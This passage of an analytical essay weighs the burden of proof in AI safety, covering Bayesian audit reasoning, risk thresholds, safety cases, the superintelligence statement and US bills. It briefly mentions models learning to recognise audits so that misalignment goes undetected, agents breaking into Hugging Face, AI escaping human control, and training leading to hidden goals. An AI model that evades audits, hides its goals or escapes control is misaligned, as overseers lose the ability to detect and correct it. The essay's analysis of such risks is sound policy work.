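Some optimists also reason that a model is safe because nobody has found anything dangerous in it, and some pessimists reason that no alignment method exists because nobody has found one. Logic textbooks call this an argument from ignorance and treat it as a fallacy, with examples such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't", though people accept the same kind of reasoning when they judge a drug safe because its trials found no side effects. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) concludes that the textbook examples are weak rather than invalid.

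How weak they are depends on the test. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give a formula for a drug that may be toxic:

P(not toxic | no effect found) = l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

Here *h* is the prior probability that the drug is toxic, *n* is the chance that the test detects a toxic drug, and *l* is the chance that it clears a harmless one.

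The formula also applies to an audit of an AI model. Suppose the model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and the audit catches 70% of misaligned models and clears 95% of aligned ones. A model that passes is then 76% likely to be aligned, and one that fails is 93% likely to be misaligned. If models learn to recognise the audit, so that it catches only 10% of the misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 50% to 51%. For the record of failed proposals, the equivalent of *n* is the chance that researchers would have found a working method by now if one existed.

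How complete the search was also matters. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and hearing that Smith hasn't said he isn't. That answer means Smith is coming if everyone has replied, but it is worthless if nobody has. A railway timetable is complete, so trains don't stop at stations that aren't on it. But nobody has a complete list of possible alignment methods, or of the situations a model might meet.

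Hahn and colleagues also asked 73 people at Cardiff University to rate how convincing short arguments were. Arguments from a reliable source scored 5.6 out of 10 and those from an unreliable one 3.2. Positive and negative evidence scored about the same, at 4.5 and 4.3. By that measure, "we found no problems" should convince people much more when it comes from an independent tester than from the company selling the model.

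### One counterexample, one working method

One failure is enough to refute a developer's claim that a safety method works in every situation, but no number of successful tests can prove it, because the next situation might be the exception. ARC's worst-case standard goes furthest, because it counts even an imagined failure as a refutation. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, hot gas had damaged the booster seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote that surviving this danger before was no guarantee of surviving it again "unless it is completely understood".

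Likewise, a pessimist who claims that no method can work can't prove it with any number of failed methods, because a single working method would refute it. Critics who have refuted the safety guarantees of twenty proposals haven't shown that a twenty-first would fail.

In practice, though, the optimist has the harder job. To refute "no method can work", somebody has to produce a method and defend the claim that it works in every situation the system will face. Smallpox campaigners could show that their method had worked by counting cases until there were none, but tests can't show that a method will work for a superintelligence. An optimist therefore needs either a proof or a lower standard, such as a small enough chance of failure.

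### How small a chance is small enough?

That depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit if the system turns out to be aligned, L the loss if it doesn't, c the cost of waiting, and *m* the chance that it is misaligned. Building is worth (1 − m)B − mL on average, and waiting is worth −c. Building is therefore the better choice only if

(1 − m)B − mL > −c

which is the same as

m < (B + c) / (B + L)

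Suppose building an aligned system brings a benefit of 1 and building a misaligned one brings a loss of 99. If waiting loses nothing, building is worthwhile only when the chance of misalignment is below 1%. If waiting loses 4, the limit rises to 5%.

Someone who is 90% confident that the system will be aligned should still wait, because building has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −9, compared with −4 for waiting. At that level of confidence, building would be better only if the loss from waiting were more than nine times the benefit of success.

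The same formula explains why courts use different standards of proof. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the limit is 50%, which is roughly the civil courts' rule that the more convincing case wins. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it is more than 91% sure.

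The record can affect the decision to build a system even if the developer still expects the system to be aligned. Suppose a developer is 98% sure that a planned model will be aligned, then lowers the figure to 93% after learning how often safety methods have stopped working on more capable models. The chance of misalignment has risen from 2% to 7%. If the highest acceptable chance is 5%, the developer should now wait.

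The chance that alignment is unsolvable is the wrong value for *m*. Someone could be certain that researchers will solve alignment by 2100 and still think a system due next year has an even chance of being misaligned.

### What the formula leaves out

The values of L and c are matters of judgement, and changing them can reverse the answer. With a benefit of 1, the limits are:

| Loss if misaligned | Waiting costs nothing | Waiting costs 4 |
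|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 50% |
| 99 | 1% | 5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

If someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, the highest risk they can accept is zero, and no evidence could ever justify building the system. Choosing that value puts the whole burden of proof on developers, so anyone who chooses it needs to defend it.

The formula also ignores the possibility that waiting may make a later attempt safer. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99, as before, and a 0.5% chance of misalignment, building now is worth 0.5. If a year of research would cut the chance to 0.2%, building next year would be worth 0.8. Waiting is then the better choice unless the delay reduces that value by more than 0.3, even though the risk is already below the 1% limit.

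Competition raises the limit on acceptable risk. Suppose a competitor will build a similar system if you don't, its system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and everyone shares the benefit or the loss. Your expected loss from waiting is then 0.2 × 99 − 0.8 × 1 = 19, so your limit is (1 + 19)/100, or 20%. This means you should build whenever you think your system is safer than your competitor's. If two companies each put their own risk at 19% and the other's at 20%, both will build, although both would be far better off if neither did. Building first may not even stop the other company. A law or agreement that binds both would remove this reason to hurry, which is one argument for having governments set the limit.

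### Safety cases

In other dangerous industries, regulators already expect the builder to show that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included the idea in their safety policies.

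Its advocates are open about shifting the burden of proof. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the change as a move from identifying failures afterwards to proving safety with evidence. *Taking control* (2023) proposes banning AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer can show that it is safe. It criticises company policies based on tests for dangerous capabilities because they let a company keep scaling up until the danger already exists.

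Wasil and colleagues defend the change by pointing to the stakes and to other industries. In the United States, a reactor design must be expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, they offer an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 on the risk that systems escape human control. If waiting does no harm, a limit that low implies a loss about 100,000 times as large as the benefit.

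Advocates of safety cases give reasons for placing the burden of proof on developers, but their comparison with reactors has limits. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve fails. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found it difficult to quantify confidence even in the much narrower claim that a model isn't capable enough to help with cyberattacks. If nobody can measure a risk as low as 1 in 100,000, requiring developers to prove that the risk is that low amounts to a ban, and advocates should argue for a ban openly.

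In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four ways to argue that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Most attention has gone to the first argument, which is the easiest to test. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concluded that this argument would probably no longer work for the most capable models. A customer who builds a product on someone else's model would like assurance that the model is aligned and therefore can't cause harm in any setting. According to the paper, no known safety case provides this.

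Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases usually rest on developers finding nothing wrong just before releasing a model. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout their design, not because test planes don't crash. Without such choices, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve what the company had already decided. Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and would rather companies concentrated on collecting evidence.

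### A prohibition until experts agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and strong public support for building it. The statement has since collected 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

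Even the statement's signatories disagree about what it demands. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (quoted in the institute's press release, Hardin 2026). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings are possible because the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or what level of risk they would have to agree on.

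In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball objected most to the statement's condition that developers show safety first. Ball didn't see how existing research could continue under that rule, and wouldn't have objected publicly if the statement had called for a permanent ban. The prohibition would last forever if building a superintelligence were the only way to learn that it is safe, but scientists could learn a good deal from weaker systems. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doesn't read it as requiring proof. He thinks developers should have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other technologies.

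Ball also argued that stopping everyone would require a global body with essentially unchecked power. That is a real downside and should be included in c. The statement lists dangers up to human extinction but doesn't weigh them against any downside of waiting, so its signatories still have to make that comparison.

The condition about public support is separate from evidence of safety, since people might not want even a perfectly safe system. In a poll published with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't quite show that, since someone can reject unregulated development and still want the country to compete.

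### Demands for a mechanism, and the cost of delay

Others put the burden of proof on pessimists. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen called their position unscientific and asked what their testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. This is a fair demand to make of a belief, since anyone who says that AI will probably kill everyone should be able to explain how it would happen and what they would expect to see first.

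Some pessimists have proposed a specific mechanism, such as Hubinger's four steps from training on long tasks to hidden goals, and researchers can test much of it on small models. But nobody can safely test what happens on the first critical try. If critics demand evidence of that part too before they accept any case for waiting, they are treating a lack of evidence as permission to build, even though no available test could have produced that evidence. Some pessimists make the opposite mistake when they go from "you can't prove it is safe" to "it will kill us". Each side could reasonably ask the other to name the results that would change its mind.

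Andreessen also argues that slowing AI down will cost lives, because AI could prevent deaths from disease and accidents. This claim about c can be quantified. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose an aligned superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included future generations and calculated that, on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

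People who stress the harm done by delay have a good argument, but only if they compare that harm with the risk of building the system. People who want to wait need some reason to think the extra time would make the system safer. A year in which companies kept training larger models and did little safety research might not lower the risk at all.

### How the US proposals divide the burden

In law, the burden of proof covers who has to prove a claim and how much they have to show. Courts state both in advance. For a new AI model, the practical question is what happens if a government official reviews the evidence and is still unsure.

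*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish information and report incidents. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, presented it as a transparency measure based on the principle "trust, but verify".

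| Measure | Who checks the model | If officials remain unsure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | The developer can't release the model without approval | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | The developer must meet federal standards, but blocking a model is up to the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
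| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Release goes ahead unless the government acts | Proposed |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly the company itself | Release goes ahead | In force |

The MONITOR Act puts the burden most clearly on the developer. A company that can't persuade the regulator can't release its model, just as the man in Wigmore's example gets no money from a doubtful investor. Under a law that only requires publication and reporting, a company can release a model that worries everyone, as long as it describes the risks. Such a law still makes companies disclose evidence they might have kept private, so outsiders can object more easily. How strict the MONITOR Act would be depends on what the regulator requires. A licence that requires only a plausible argument could be easier to get than one that requires showing that the chance of misalignment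 is below 1%.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, which matters if companies never release their most dangerous models. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could also require meaningful human oversight and limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, so it could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

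The FRONTIER Act has changed since Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. The original would have required risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment and overridden some new state laws, as Policy Gradients explained. The revised bill would not override those laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

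Other proposals have been stricter or more permissive. In September, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The summary in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) mentions no provision for lifting the ban if there is evidence of safety. That month, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

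None of these federal proposals had become law by 4 December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors released an outline on 19 November, is the only one of the three main proposals with a Republican backer.

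The White House, without waiting for Congress, has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. A later administration could drop that approach much more easily than it could get a law repealed.

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the Act passed. But until the rest of the Act applied, a company could go ahead unless the Secretary found a reason to stop it, so the government would still bear most of the burden of proof.
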